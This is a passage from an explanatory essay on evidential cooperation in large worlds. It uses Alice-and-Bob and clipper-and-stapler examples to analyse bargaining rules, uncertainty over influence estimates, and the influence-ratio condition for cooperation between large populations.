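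The Nash bargaining solution doesn't have this problem. It is the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point, which is the outcome each expects if there is no deal. Measuring Alice's gains in cents makes every product a hundred times larger, so the same transfer still maximises the product. For a transfer of x dollars, the product is (0.5x − 1)(2.5 − x), which is zero at $2 and $2.50 and largest halfway between them, at $2.25. At that transfer, Alice expects to gain 12.5 cents and Bob 25 cents.

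John Nash showed that the product rule is the only solution that satisfies four axioms. The outcome should leave no available gains unused. It should not depend on the units in which we measure either player's utility, or on which player we list first. It should also stay the same if outcomes that the players would not have chosen become unavailable (the independence of irrelevant alternatives).

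Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced the last axiom with a different one. Under their axiom, if the set of possible outcomes grows so that Alice's best possible outcome improves while Bob's stays the same, Alice should not end up with less than before. For two players, this leads to a solution in which each gets the same fraction of the most they could gain from any deal the other would accept. Alice could gain at most 25 cents, if Bob sent $2.50, and Bob could gain at most 50 cents, if he sent $2. Each gets half of their maximum gain if Bob sends $2.25, the same transfer as before.

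The two solutions agree here because each extra dollar from Bob raises Alice's gain by a fixed amount and lowers Bob's by a fixed amount. They can differ if Bob has only $2.30 to send. The Nash solution stays at $2.25, since this limit removes only options the players would not have chosen. But the most that Alice could gain is now 15 cents, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution falls to about $2.19. (This assumes that no deal has Alice pay only some of the time.) Whether the lower payment is fairer depends on whether sums that Bob was never going to send should count in Alice's favour.

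### The Nash solution as a focal point

In ECL, a rule for dividing gains is useful to Alice only if her adopting it is evidence that Bob adopts it too. Treutlein therefore looks for a focal point, an option that people tend to pick when they are trying to match one another without communicating. He thinks the Nash solution is a good candidate because it is easy to state and several sets of plausible axioms lead to it. Models of actual bargaining also support it. In one, two players take turns making offers, and each refusal carries some chance that the talks break down. As that chance approaches zero, the outcome approaches the Nash solution.

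He finds the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution less convincing, partly because its axioms become contrived with more than two players. It also gives an odd result when two of three players share a goal. Suppose one unit of benefit is to be divided between that goal and the third player's goal. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives half to each goal, whereas the Nash solution gives two thirds to the shared goal, which is the total the two players would have received if their goals had differed from each other.

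Treutlein also reports that his literature searches found more than ten times as many papers on the Nash solution. He concedes that this may be because Nash was famous and his solution came first, which need not be true on other planets. He acknowledges that the whole argument is informal. It rests on the psychological guess that if Alice looks for plausible axioms and finds some, Bob will look too and find the same ones.

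There is some evidence against that guess. Finnveden considered this game and thought equal expected gains would probably be the most natural terms. So two people who had thought carefully about ECL, and knew of each other's work, favour rules that give different sums. The difference does no harm in this game, because Alice pays $1 under either rule and would be content with either transfer. It could do harm if both players had to choose an amount. Treutlein gives an example in which many pairs of actions lead to the same Nash solution. If the players pick from different pairs, one of them can end up worse off than with no deal. He thinks such ties would be rare, and that the most symmetrical pair would often stand out.

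Doubt about the rule can also lower Alice's influence. Suppose her estimate of 0.5 assumed that Bob would look for the same kind of deal as she does. If she now thinks there is a one in four chance that he is using a quite different scheme, and that her choice would then have no bearing on his, her influence falls to 0.375. She would then need $2.67 from him, which is more than he will send. She also cannot settle her beliefs about Bob before choosing a rule. Treutlein points out that what she should infer about Bob depends partly on how she decides to respond to him, while Bob is trying to work out the same thing about her.

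### The case against adding up utilities

Oesterheld suggested instead that every cooperator maximise the same sum of everyone's utility functions, rescaled to make them comparable. Part of this proposal is sound, because Treutlein proves that if agents have a smooth range of options and their contributions add up, they leave gains unused unless they all maximise the same weighted sum. For example, if Alice could prevent two units of suffering by giving up one artwork and Bob could prevent three, both goals would be better served if Bob prevented a little more suffering and Alice made a little more art.

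The dispute is about how to choose the weights. One method, variance normalisation, rescales each utility function so that all of them have the same variance across the available options. Its supporters argue that this gives everyone an equal say. CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a post by Lukas Gloor, mentions another advantage, which is that the method gives hard-to-promote values extra weight on the rare occasions when somebody can do a lot for them.

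Treutlein objects that variance normalisation can leave a participant worse off than no compromise. In his example, one player can give up 1 unit of utility to give the other 3. The other has nothing to offer in return, because the act it prefers is already best for the first player. Both utility functions have the same variance, so the normalised sum is highest if the first player makes the sacrifice. But if the first player foresees this, it has no reason to take part.

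In Alice and Bob's game, no set of weights on their gains would settle the terms. Each dollar Bob sends lowers his expected gain by a dollar and raises Alice's by 50 cents. The weighted sum is therefore highest when he sends nothing if her gains count for less than twice as much as his, and when he sends all he has if they count for more. If they count for exactly twice as much, every transfer is equally good. Alice and Bob need a rule that picks the amount directly, as the bargaining solutions do.

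### Believed gains and realised gains

The bargaining solutions above use each agent's own estimate of what a deal is worth, so the terms change if Alice's influence is 0.45 instead of 0.5 and Bob knows it. She now needs at least $2.22, and the Nash solution rises to $2.36, halfway between that and Bob's limit of $2.50. She expects to gain about 6 cents from this deal, less than before. But if both follow it, she ends up with $1.36 instead of $1.25, and the extra 11 cents come from Bob.

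It seems odd to reward Alice for her doubts. Perhaps a fair rule should consider the money that each would have if both kept to the deal, which is x − 1 for Alice and 5 − x for Bob. The following table compares the possible terms when both influences are 0.5:

| Rule | Transfer | Alice's expected gain | Bob's expected gain | Alice's money if both follow | Bob's money if both follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
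| Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky | $2.25 | $0.125 | $0.25 | $1.25 | $2.75 |
| Equal expected gains | $2.33 | $0.17 | $0.17 | $1.33 | $2.67 |
| Equal money if both follow | $3.00 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $2.00 | $2.00 |

Bob won't agree to the equal split of the money, even though it looks the fairest to an outsider, because he expects to lose 50 cents by sending $3. The closest they could come to it is for him to send $2.50, which leaves him with no expected gain. Realised gains can therefore only help to choose among the deals that both agents already have reason to follow, and which deals those are depends on the agents' beliefs. Treutlein also insists that each participant should expect to gain, given their own beliefs.

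Within that range, it is unclear whether believed or realised gains should count. Using believed gains avoids having to decide whose estimate is more accurate. If Alice's influence is lower only because she has different information, there may be no better figure to use. If she has reasoned badly, however, Bob gets a worse deal because of her error. A rule that counted realised gains would protect him from this, but Alice and Bob would also have to find that rule independently.

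### What counts as having no deal

Each of these rules also needs a disagreement point. So far this has been the outcome in which neither player cooperates. It is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither player could do better by changing their own choice alone. Treutlein regards this as a natural default for ECL, but not an obviously correct one. In ordinary bargaining, the disagreement point is what happens if talks fail, but agents in ECL don't negotiate.

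The choice affects the terms. Suppose Alice would have to give up another arrangement, worth 10 cents to her, to deal with Bob. She then needs at least $2.20 from him, and the Nash solution rises from $2.25 to $2.35. Bob will arrive at the same sum only if he knows about her alternative and agrees that it counts. Finnveden raises a similar worry about his own proposal. It compares following a deal only with pursuing one's own values, but agents could also look for other schemes of cooperation that suit them better.

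More troublingly, players could choose their default actions to improve their bargaining position. Nash analysed this in 1953. In an example from Treutlein, both players get 3 if each does what is best for itself. One of them also has an action that would lower its own payoff to 2 and the other's to −3. If this threat sets the disagreement point, the Nash solution gives the player making the threat 4.75 and the threatened player 2.5, which is less than the 3 it would have got if neither had looked for a compromise.

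Treutlein doubts that threats should matter much in ECL. People often can't commit themselves to carrying out a threat that would hurt them too, and it seems reasonable for rational agents not to give in to coercion. In ECL nobody even makes an explicit threat. But he leaves the question open, since the same reasons that make bargaining theory relevant to ECL might make threats relevant too. Alice and Bob at least avoid the problem, because the worst that either can do to the other is to keep their money, which is already the default. (With three or more agents, the default must also allow for smaller groups that cooperate without the rest.)

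### Why equilibrium does not settle the terms

Game theorists often narrow down the possible outcomes of a game by asking which are equilibria. The usual equilibrium concept doesn't help with ECL because it holds the other players' choices fixed when evaluating a change in one player's choice. In Alice and Bob's game, this rules out every deal.

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed an alternative, the dependency equilibrium. This is a joint belief about everyone's actions under which each action taken is best, given what it indicates about the others' actions. It suits EDT, which evaluates actions by the same conditional expectations. If Alice and Bob are both certain to pay, the probability of Bob's action given that Alice refuses is undefined. The definition avoids this by treating the certain belief as the limit of a sequence of beliefs in which every action has positive probability.

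Many deals are dependency equilibria. Spohn showed that in a two-player game, any outcome at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium. Treutlein extends this result to Bayesian games, in which players are unsure of one another's types, meaning their values, options and beliefs. In these games, any outcome qualifies if it is at least as good for every type as a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type does the best it can given its beliefs about whom it faces, with the others' strategies held fixed. Game theorists call results like this folk theorems, after a well-known one about repeated games.

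The proof constructs suitable beliefs for any deal that both players prefer to the equilibrium without cooperation. Under these beliefs, both almost certainly follow the deal, but there is a tiny chance that both fall back on the equilibrium. If Alice refuses to pay, she can infer that the unlikely case has occurred and that Bob isn't paying either. Refusing therefore gets her no more than she would get without cooperation, so following the deal is at least as good. The same is true for Bob.

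These beliefs make each player's choice nearly conclusive evidence about the other's, so they give both players an influence of 1. The theorem therefore supports every transfer from $1 to $5 in Alice and Bob's game. Even if we allowed only joint beliefs that give each player an influence of 0.5, every transfer from $2 to $2.50 would still be an equilibrium. The equilibrium concept shows that cooperation can be consistent with EDT, but it doesn't determine which transfer Alice and Bob should choose.

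A dependency equilibrium also assumes that all the players share the same beliefs about how everyone's actions depend on their types, which distant agents may not. Treutlein calls this assumption too restrictive unless something, such as repeated interaction, makes their beliefs agree, and uses it only as a starting point.

### When Bob does not know Alice's estimate

Now suppose that Alice's influence is either 0.4 or 0.6. She knows which, but Bob thinks the two are equally likely. His own influence is still 0.5 in either case, and both of them know this.

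The doubtful Alice, with an influence of 0.4, needs at least $2.50 from Bob. The confident Alice, with an influence of 0.6, needs at least $1.67. Bob doesn't know which Alice he faces, so he must send the same amount either way. If he sends $2.50, both types are willing to pay, but he expects to gain nothing. If he sends less, only the confident Alice will pay. He then has only a 50% chance of facing someone whose choice depends on his, so his overall influence halves to 0.25. With that influence, he will send at most $1.25, which is too little even for the confident Alice.

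So no deal lets everyone who takes part expect to gain, even though Alice's influence averages 0.5 and a deal would have been possible if it were known to be 0.5. The confident Alice loses the most. If Bob had known her estimate, they could have agreed on any amount between $1.67 and $2.50.

If Alice were unsure of her own influence, she could average over the possibilities. But if she knows her influence and only Bob is unsure of it, each possible type of Alice decides using her own estimate. The terms then have to be acceptable to the type with the lower estimate, or that type won't cooperate.

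A smaller spread between the two possible estimates rules out fewer transfers. If the estimates are 0.45 and 0.55, both types and Bob would accept any transfer between $2.22 and $2.50. The range has shrunk from 50 cents to 28 cents, and it disappears when the estimates reach 0.4 and 0.6.

### How a larger surplus helps

Suppose instead that Alice's dollar is worth $10 to Bob. If both types of Alice pay, he is willing to send up to $5, so any transfer between $2.50 and $5 is acceptable to everyone. He could also aim at the confident Alice alone by sending between $1.67 and $2.50. But he could expect to gain at most 83 cents that way, whereas he expects to gain about $2.40 if he sends $2.60 and both types pay. Both types of Alice would prefer this too, so nobody has a reason to leave the doubtful one out.

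The Nash solution has a version for such cases. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten raise each type's gain to the power of its probability before multiplying. Treutlein, who adopts this weighting, notes that the solution then stays the same if we split one type into two identical ones. In the $10 game, we maximise

(0.4x − 1)^½ × (0.6x − 1)^½ × (5 − x),

which gives a transfer of about $3.60. If Bob had known that Alice's influence was 0.5, the Nash solution would have been $3.50. The uncertainty costs him 10 cents, because the doubtful Alice has little to gain and the product is sensitive to small gains. But the deal survives, and Bob could misjudge the fair sum by a dollar in either direction without driving anyone away.

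A surplus that would look wasteful if both estimates were known can therefore keep a deal possible when they aren't. The surplus needed depends on how far apart the possible estimates are. For estimates of 0.4 and 0.6, any gift worth more than $5 to Bob allows a deal with both types of Alice, so the original game only just fails. For estimates of 0.3 and 0.7, the gift must be worth more than $6.67. If it is worth between $5.71 and $6.67, Bob can make a deal only with the confident Alice, and the doubtful one gets nothing.

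The result also depends on Bob having the same influence on both types. Suppose his influence is 0.8 on the confident Alice and 0.2 on the doubtful one, perhaps because he reasons more like the confident one. The average is still 0.5, so a deal with both types is no easier than before. But if he seeks a deal with the confident Alice alone, his overall influence rises from 0.25 to 0.4. In the original $5 game he would then send her up to $2, more than the $1.67 she needs.

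### Letting each type pay a different amount

So far Alice could pay only her whole dollar or nothing. If she can pay any part of it, with Bob receiving five times what she pays, a deal in the original game becomes possible again. Suppose Bob sends $1.60, the confident Alice pays 90 cents and the doubtful Alice pays 60 cents. The confident Alice expects to gain 0.6 × $1.60 − $0.90, or 6 cents, and the doubtful Alice expects to gain 4 cents. If Alice follows the deal, Bob receives $4.50 or $3, which is $3.75 on average. Since his influence is 0.5, he expects to gain 0.5 × $3.75 − $1.60, or 27.5 cents.

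Bob doesn't need to know which Alice he faces, because she adjusts her payment to fit her estimate. Under this deal, only her average influence matters, as it did when she was unsure of it herself. The weakness is that the confident Alice might prefer to pay 60 cents, as if she were the doubtful one.

Buyers and sellers face the same temptation, since a buyer can gain by seeming less keen than he is and a seller by seeming more reluctant. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied the case where each privately knows what an item is worth to them and neither can be sure that a sale would benefit both. They proved that, without an outside subsidy, any procedure that both are willing to take part in and that gives neither a reason to misrepresent their valuation must leave some worthwhile sales unmade.

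Their theorem doesn't carry over directly to Alice and Bob. It concerns traders whose offers or reports affect the terms, but Alice sends no message, so she can't raise Bob's transfer by exaggerating her doubts. The theorem also assumes that each trader evaluates a lie while holding the other's strategy fixed. If Alice and Bob reasoned that way, neither would pay anything. Under EDT, the confident Alice has to consider what paying only 60 cents would indicate about Bob.

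She would save 30 cents. This is worth doing unless it lowers the probability that Bob sends his $1.60 by at least 0.19, which is nearly a third of the effect of refusing to pay at all. If Bob reasons as she does, her willingness to tilt the deal in her own favour may well be evidence that he tilts it in his. But it is hard to say how strong this evidence is, and if it is weak, the earlier problem is as serious as before. Private estimates can therefore still do harm when the two can't exchange messages. The lack of messages removes one way of exploiting these estimates, but it also prevents Bob from finding out which estimate Alice has.

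### Simple rules instead of exact terms

Few agents could do these calculations for every other agent in the universe. CLR describes an ideal procedure in which each agent works out the values and circumstances of all the others, then weights their goals so that everyone expects to gain equally. It advises people not to attempt this, but to follow simple rules that roughly approximate the ideal, which it calls cooperation heuristics. One example is to help other agents' values when you can do a lot for them while giving up little, and to avoid harming those values for a small gain.

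A rule like this is robust for the same reason as the $10 gift. Suppose two agents each help the other only if the recipient gains at least ten times what the helper gives up. An agent who gives up 1 unit and may receive 10 expects to gain if it estimates its influence to be above 0.1. The rule works whether the agents' estimates are 0.4 and 0.6 or 0.2 and 0.8, so neither has to guess the other's estimate precisely. They only need to be fairly confident that both estimates are above 0.1.

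Agents who help only when the recipient gains much more than the helper gives up will miss deals with smaller gains. In the $1-for-$5 game, each dollar that Bob sends is worth only a dollar to Alice, so under this rule he would send nothing. If the threshold is low enough that Alice still sends her dollar, she loses it. To benefit from the rule, she would need other agents who can help her while giving up little, so it works badly for her if her values are hard for anyone to promote. CLR warns that if everyone just does something that is good for most values, some values could predictably lose out, even though each of these actions looks cooperative.

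Agents can also be biased when choosing a rule. CLR calls it "superrationalizing" when the rule people think they are following differs from the one that actually guides them. Agents with popular values might decide that supporting whatever most others favour is enough, without noticing that they like this rule because it suits them. For an equally partial reason, agents with unusual values might settle on a rule that takes special care of minorities. Neither group should expect the other to choose the same rule, because its real reason for choosing that rule applies only to itself. A confident Alice who persuades herself that 60 cents is a fair contribution makes the same mistake.

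For this reason, CLR suggests that the safest way to cooperate is to work on priorities that one's own values share with others. This leaves less room for error than doing something that only other agents value, though the possible gains are smaller. CLR also recommends concentrating on values that people on Earth hold, because we understand them best. If agents elsewhere do likewise, each set of values will get help mainly from those who know it well. CLR describes its post as highly speculative and concedes that the practical advice leaves a lot to intuition. It hopes that if people sincerely try to be impartial, their mistakes will help any given set of values about as often as they harm it. Random errors may balance out this way, but people will tend to neglect values that are hard to understand or promote. CLR proposes giving such values extra weight, but agents who never communicate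 would then have to agree on how much.

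## Two large populations with different values

So far, Alice and Bob have mostly bargained as a pair. In a large universe, each of them belongs to a large population with its own values, and a deal has to suit both populations. Finnveden works through this case by giving Alice and Bob new goals.

Alice now wants as many paperclips as possible to exist, wherever they are. Where she lives, a paperclip costs $6 to make and a staple costs $1. Bob wants as many staples as possible, and where he lives each costs $6. Alice can make six staples by giving up one paperclip, so her leverage is 6. Bob can make one paperclip by giving up one staple, so his leverage is 1. Each has an influence of 0.1 on the other.

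If Alice and Bob are the only two agents, no deal would benefit them both. The product of their influences is 0.01, and multiplying it by their leverages gives 0.06, far below the 1 needed for a deal between two agents. Alice would want more than ten paperclips from Bob for each one she gives up, but he would make at most 0.6.

### When one's own kind compromises too

Now suppose there are a million agents like Alice and a million like Bob, which Finnveden calls clippers and staplers. Clippers' choices are also evidence about one another. If one clipper follows a deal, every other clipper is 20 percentage points more likely to follow it, so the clippers' own-kind influence, c_AA, is 0.2. The staplers' own-kind influence, c_BB, is also 0.2.

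If Alice follows the deal, she should expect 100,000 more staplers to make paperclips, but also 200,000 more clippers to make staples instead of paperclips. Each paperclip they don't make is as much of a loss to her as one she doesn't make herself. Her own sacrifice is negligible compared with theirs, so the main downside of cooperating is the evidence that other clippers will compromise too.

Suppose that under the deal, each clipper gives up one paperclip to make six staples, and each stapler gives up x staples to make x paperclips. Alice expects to gain if 100,000x is more than 200,000, so x must be above 2. A stapler who follows the deal should expect 100,000 more clippers to make six staples each and 200,000 more staplers to give up x staples each. He expects to gain if x is below 3. If x is 2.5, each clipper expects 50,000 more paperclips to exist, and each stapler expects 100,000 more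 staples.

A deal becomes possible once Alice has to consider the other clippers, because nearly all of the cost then depends on her influence, as the gain already did. When she was alone, she was certain to lose her own paperclip and had an influence of only 0.1 on whether she got anything for it, so she compared 0.1 with 1. In a large population, she compares 0.1 with 0.2, which is her influence on the other clippers.

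For the general condition, let n_A be the number of clippers and n_B the number of staplers. Each clipper gives up l_A and thereby adds g_B to the staplers' goal, while each stapler gives up l_B and adds g_A to the clippers' goal. If one agent's own sacrifice is negligible, clippers expect to gain when

n_B × c_AB × g_A > n_A × c_AA × l_A,

and staplers expect to gain when

n_A × c_BA × g_B > n_B × c_BB × l_B.

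As with two agents, if either side can scale its part up or down, some deal satisfies both conditions exactly when the product of the left-hand sides exceeds the product of the right-hand sides. The numbers of agents cancel, which leaves Finnveden's condition for populations:

(c_AB × c_BA) / (c_AA × c_BB) × (g_B / l_A) × (g_A / l_B) > 1.

The first fraction, the influence ratio, is 0.01/0.04, or 0.25, here. Multiplying it by the leverages gives 1.5, which is also the upper limit of 3 paperclips divided by the lower limit of 2.

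A deal can also be possible between smaller populations. For these, we can use a clipper's average influence on all clippers, including herself. Her influence on herself is 1, so with n clippers the average is 0.2 + 0.8/n. (Finnveden suggests this adjustment in a footnote, though his formula leaves out the division by n.) If the groups are the same size, a deal is possible once each has at least 18 agents.

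### Doubts that cancel out

With two agents, a deal became harder whenever Alice lowered her estimate of her influence. In the population condition, her influence on staplers is in the numerator and her influence on other clippers is in the denominator, so halving both estimates leaves the condition unchanged.

The two sides can therefore disagree widely about how much correlation there is in general. Suppose the staplers are sceptical and estimate their influence at 0.001 on each clipper and 0.002 on each other stapler, while the clippers keep their estimates of 0.1 and 0.2. The influence ratio is still 0.25, and the terms are unchanged because each side's limit depends only on the ratio of its own two estimates. Unlike a lone agent, a group can't get better terms by being generally doubtful.

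Doubt about decision theory has the same effect. If a clipper gives EDT only 1% credence and weights its verdict accordingly, the expected benefit from the staplers and the expected loss from other clippers both become a hundred times smaller. At 2.5 paperclips per stapler, she still expects a net gain of 500 paperclips, compared with the one she is certain to lose. Under Treutlein's wager, a large number of agents makes correlations dominate her decision. Whether those correlations favour cooperation depends on the influence ratio and the leverages, which don't improve with more agents.

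The numbers of clippers and staplers cancel as long as both sides know them. If there are ten times as many staplers as clippers, each stapler has to make only between 0.2 and 0.3 paperclips per clipper's paperclip. If there are ten times as many clippers, each stapler has to make between 20 and 30. A stapler who can't afford that many can make fewer if each clipper gives up less in return. (This assumes that costs and benefits stay proportional, with no diminishing returns.)

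A known share of dropouts also leaves the room for agreement unchanged in proportion. Suppose everyone knows that half of the clippers will never follow any deal. Staplers can then expect only half as many extra staples, but a clipper who follows the deal can also expect only half as many clippers to give up paperclips. The limits fall from 2 and 3 paperclips to 1 and 1.5, so each stapler makes half as many paperclips.

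This helps with the problem of private estimates. Leaving out the doubtful Alice halved Bob's influence but not the confident Alice's sacrifice. In a large population, leaving out half the clippers also halves the remaining clippers' sacrifice. Some members may find the terms unacceptable, but the rest can still trade if everyone knows roughly how many will refuse.

### Disagreement about numbers

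The group sizes cancel only if both sides agree on them. Alice's and Bob's limits each depend on their own estimate of how many clippers there are for each stapler.

Suppose clippers believe there are two clippers for every stapler, while staplers believe there are two staplers for every clipper. A clipper now needs more than 4 paperclips from each stapler, but a stapler will make fewer than 1.5, because each thinks those making sacrifices on her own side outnumber those on the other two to one. The most a stapler will make, divided by the least a clipper needs, falls from 1.5 to 0.375, and the deal fails. It also fails under much smaller disagreements, as long as each side thinks it makes up more than about 55% of the two populations combined.

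The opposite mistake would make a deal easier to reach. If each side thought the other was twice as numerous, clippers would accept anything above 1 paperclip and staplers would make up to 6. Finnveden expects this mistake to be rarer, because an agent who finds that she is a clipper has some evidence that clippers are common, just as drawing a red ball from an urn is evidence that many of the balls are red.

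Even a little evidence of this sort can matter. Suppose everyone starts out thinking that one kind outnumbers the other two to one, and that either kind is equally likely to be the majority. If Alice treats herself as a random draw from all the agents, learning that she is a clipper raises her probability that clippers are the majority to two thirds. Her expected numbers of clippers and staplers are then in the ratio 5 to 4. A stapler who reasons the same way gets 4 to 5. This multiplies the earlier 1.5 by (4/5)², or 0.64, which gives 0.96, just too low for a deal.

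Neither side has made a mistake. They started from the same beliefs and updated on different information, and they would have made the deal if they could have agreed on terms before learning which kind they were. Philosophers disagree about whether agents should draw conclusions about their own numbers in this way, so the problem may be less serious for some agents than for others.

### An upper bound on the influence ratio

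Finnveden suspects that the influence ratio is below 1 in all reasonable situations, since agents should usually have more influence on those who resemble them. He considers a possible exception in which a person follows EDT and thinks that few other people do but that many AI systems will. She might have more influence on the average AI system than on the average person. But those AI systems would have little influence on people, which should bring the ratio back down.

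Suppose one clipper in ten and nine staplers in ten follow EDT, and an EDT agent has an influence of 0.5 on any other EDT agent and none on anyone else. Alice, a clipper, then has an average influence of 0.45 on staplers and 0.05 on clippers, so she has nine times as much influence on the other kind as on her own. Bob, a stapler, has the same two averages, so he has a ninth as much influence on the other kind as on his own. The product of these two ratios is exactly 1, because the share of EDT agents in each population cancels out.

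Finnveden does not prove that the ratio stays below 1, and says he has not worked out what conditions the agents' beliefs would have to meet for this to hold. A common prior is enough to keep the ratio from exceeding 1, at least for large groups of interchangeable members. The derivation below is not Finnveden's and has not been independently checked.

Suppose all the agents share one prior, and that any two clippers are as closely correlated as any other two. Suppose the same is true of any two staplers, and of any clipper and stapler. As in the two-agent case, each influence is a covariance divided by the variance of the influencing agent's own choice. So c_AA is the covariance of two clippers' choices divided by the variance of a clipper's choice, and c_AB is the covariance of a clipper's and a stapler's choices divided by the same variance. These variances cancel in the influence ratio,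 as do the staplers', leaving

(covariance of a clipper and a stapler)² / (covariance of two clippers × covariance of two staplers).

Now let S be the share of clippers who follow the deal and T the share of staplers who do. The variance of S is the average covariance over all pairs of clippers, counting each clipper paired with herself. In a large group, almost every pair consists of two different clippers, so the variance of S is practically equal to the covariance of two clippers. Likewise, the variance of T is practically equal to the covariance of two staplers. The covariance of S and T is the covariance of a clipper and a stapler. The influence ratio is therefore

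Cov(S, T)² / (Var(S) × Var(T)).

This is the square of the correlation coefficient between the two shares. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the squared covariance of two quantities never exceeds the product of their variances. So the influence ratio can't exceed 1, and it reaches 1 only if the two shares rise and fall exactly in step. In the clippers and staplers example, the ratio of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation coefficient of 0.5.

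The bound is exact for smaller groups if own-kind influence includes each agent's influence on herself. With one agent on each side, the ratio is the squared correlation coefficient that determined whether Alice and Bob had a deal.

Agents with a common prior can therefore reach a deal only if the product of their leverages is above 1. This is also the condition for some deal to benefit both groups if everyone follows it. Weak correlation between the groups can prevent such a deal, but no pattern of correlation can make both groups expect to gain when no terms would benefit both.

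### How different priors break the bound

Without a common prior, both groups can expect to gain from an exchange that is bad for both. Suppose all the agents are considering an argument for cooperation that is equally likely to be persuasive or not. Clippers think that if it is persuasive, all the staplers and 75% of the clippers will follow the deal, and that if it isn't, none of the staplers and 25% of the clippers will.

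Alice should be 75% confident that the argument is persuasive if she follows the deal, and 25% confident if she doesn't. Her influence on each stapler is therefore 0.5. The probability that another clipper follows the deal is 0.625 if she does and 0.375 if she doesn't, so her influence on other clippers is only 0.25 each. Staplers believe the reverse, that all the clippers will make the same choice and the staplers will be divided. So c_BA is also 0.5 and c_BB is 0.25, which makes the influence ratio 4.

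Each group's beliefs are consistent, and the four influences satisfy the bound when we calculate them all from the same group's beliefs. The ratio of 4 comes from combining two influences that clippers estimate with two that staplers estimate.

Now suppose that giving up a paperclip produces only 0.7 staples, and vice versa. With a million agents on each side, a clipper who follows the deal expects to gain 350,000 paperclips from staplers and lose 250,000 from clippers, a net gain of 100,000. Each stapler expects the same net gain in staples. In effect, the two groups are betting against each other about which of them is more divided. But if everyone follows the deal, each side gives up a million of what it wants and gets only 700,000 back.

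Different priors can also rule out good deals. If each group expects its own members to all make the same choice and the other group to be divided, own-kind influence is 1 and influence on the other kind is 0.5. The influence ratio is then 0.25, even though each group believes that the two shares rise and fall together.

### How much leverage a low ratio requires

The smaller the influence ratio, the more leverage the two sides need. The table assumes that both are in the same position, with equal influence and equal leverage:

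| Own-kind influence relative to influence on the other kind | Influence ratio | Product of leverages must exceed | Each side's leverage must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times as large | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 times as large | 0.01 | 100 | 10 |
| 100 times as large | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 100 |

If Alice has ten times as much influence on her own kind as on the other kind, she should help the other kind only when their goal would gain more than ten times what hers would lose. The simplest policy, helping whenever their goal would gain more than hers would lose, is right only if she has equal influence on both kinds.

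In Oesterheld's example, an agent who lives where little suffering is left has a leverage of 100. This is high, since most people are not 100 times better at pursuing other people's goals than their own. Yet at a ratio of 0.0001, she would only break even, and only if her partner's leverage were also 100. At a ratio of 0.25, the same leverages would leave a great deal of room for agreement.

### Why correlated agents might share values

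In DiGiovanni's model, where agents are much more correlated with those who share their values, the ratio is low. He concludes that ECL may not guide action for humans and early AI systems, and probably not for advanced superintelligences either. When he later shared the argument on a forum, he wrote that he thought it basically held up.

If "much more" means ten times, the table gives a ratio of 0.01, because the tenfold gap counts once for each side. A simple example, which is not DiGiovanni's, shows how easily the ratio can become small. Suppose there are two styles of reasoning, and agents with the same style always choose alike, while agents with different styles choose independently. If 90% of clippers have one style and 90% of staplers have the other, two clippers share a style 82% of the time, and a clipper and a stapler 18% of the time. If agents can't tell which style they have,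 the influence ratio is (0.18/0.82)², or about 0.05. The product of the two leverages would then have to exceed about 21, which is much more than in Finnveden's example.

DiGiovanni's conclusion can therefore hold even if the decisions of agents with different values are correlated. A strong tendency for agents with the same values to reason alike is enough to rule out all but the most lopsided opportunities to cooperate.

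### Buhler's argument from shared origins

Jim Buhler gives a reason to expect such a tendency in *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio*. He wrote the piece in 2023 and published it later, warning that it might not reflect his current views. He also thought DiGiovanni's version of the case was better. In it, Buhler accepts that people should cooperate in this way in theory, but doubts that it should change what they do in practice.

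He argues that three things must be true for it to do so. Alice must have a non-trivial number of correlated counterparts with different values. She must be able to find out what those values are and how common each one is, at least well enough to find useful rules of thumb. And she must know how to promote the resulting compromise better than she would by pursuing her own goal. Buhler concentrates on her ability to find out the values.

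An advocate of ECL might say that Alice's counterparts have much the same mix of values as other agents willing to cooperate on the basis of correlated decisions. She could then estimate that mix from what she knows about evolution and intelligent life. Buhler replies that correlated decisions probably come from a shared origin, such as similar genes, experiences or mental architecture, which also shapes what agents value. So a correlation between Alice's decision and another agent's is evidence that the other agent's values are closer to hers than a random cooperator's would be.

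Buhler imagines that Alice, after lunch, faces a prisoner's dilemma against either her pre-lunch self or a random agent from elsewhere in the universe who accepts the reasoning behind ECL but has no common origin with her. Her earlier self seems far more likely to choose as she does. Buhler compares this to finding two animals that look and behave exactly alike. Such animals usually share an ancestor, although unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features.

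Like Arif, Buhler thinks that for two agents who accept EDT to be correlated, they must also form beliefs in similar ways and have seen compatible evidence, which he considers very contrived. How Alice responds to an argument may depend on her mood or on who presents it, so even two versions of her on different days may not be correlated.

Buhler also rejects the weaker claim that, although most of Alice's counterparts share her values, the rest have a typical mix. An agent with different values who still decides as Alice does must have reached that decision in one of a few unusual ways, so she has no reason to expect its values to be typical. Predicting those values would take extremely accurate simulations, which would probably use more resources than she could gain from trade. He concludes that her correlated counterparts either have roughly her values or have values she can hardly predict.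 If she acts on a guess, she is more likely to waste her effort than to benefit from cooperation.

The second possibility reduces her leverage rather than her influence. Suppose Alice knows that her counterparts want one of ten things but can't tell which, and each takes as many resources to make as a staple. If she picks one at random, she has a 10% chance of helping them, which cuts her leverage from 6 to 0.6. If they know equally little about what she wants, the product of leverages falls from 6 to 0.06, and the deal fails for any influence ratio consistent with a common prior.

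Buhler notes in passing that even if very few counterparts have different values, the gains might still be fairly large if there are enough counterparts in total. But population size cancels out of the population condition, so a huge population can't make a bad deal worthwhile.

### Does fragile correlation matter?

The population condition also affects how much weight Buhler's other points deserve. If moods and small accidents weaken all correlations by the same proportion, the ratio doesn't change. Alice would have less influence on staplers, but also less on other clippers, so she would have less to lose by cooperating. Fragility counts against cooperation only if it weakens her correlation with staplers by a larger proportion than her correlation with other clippers.

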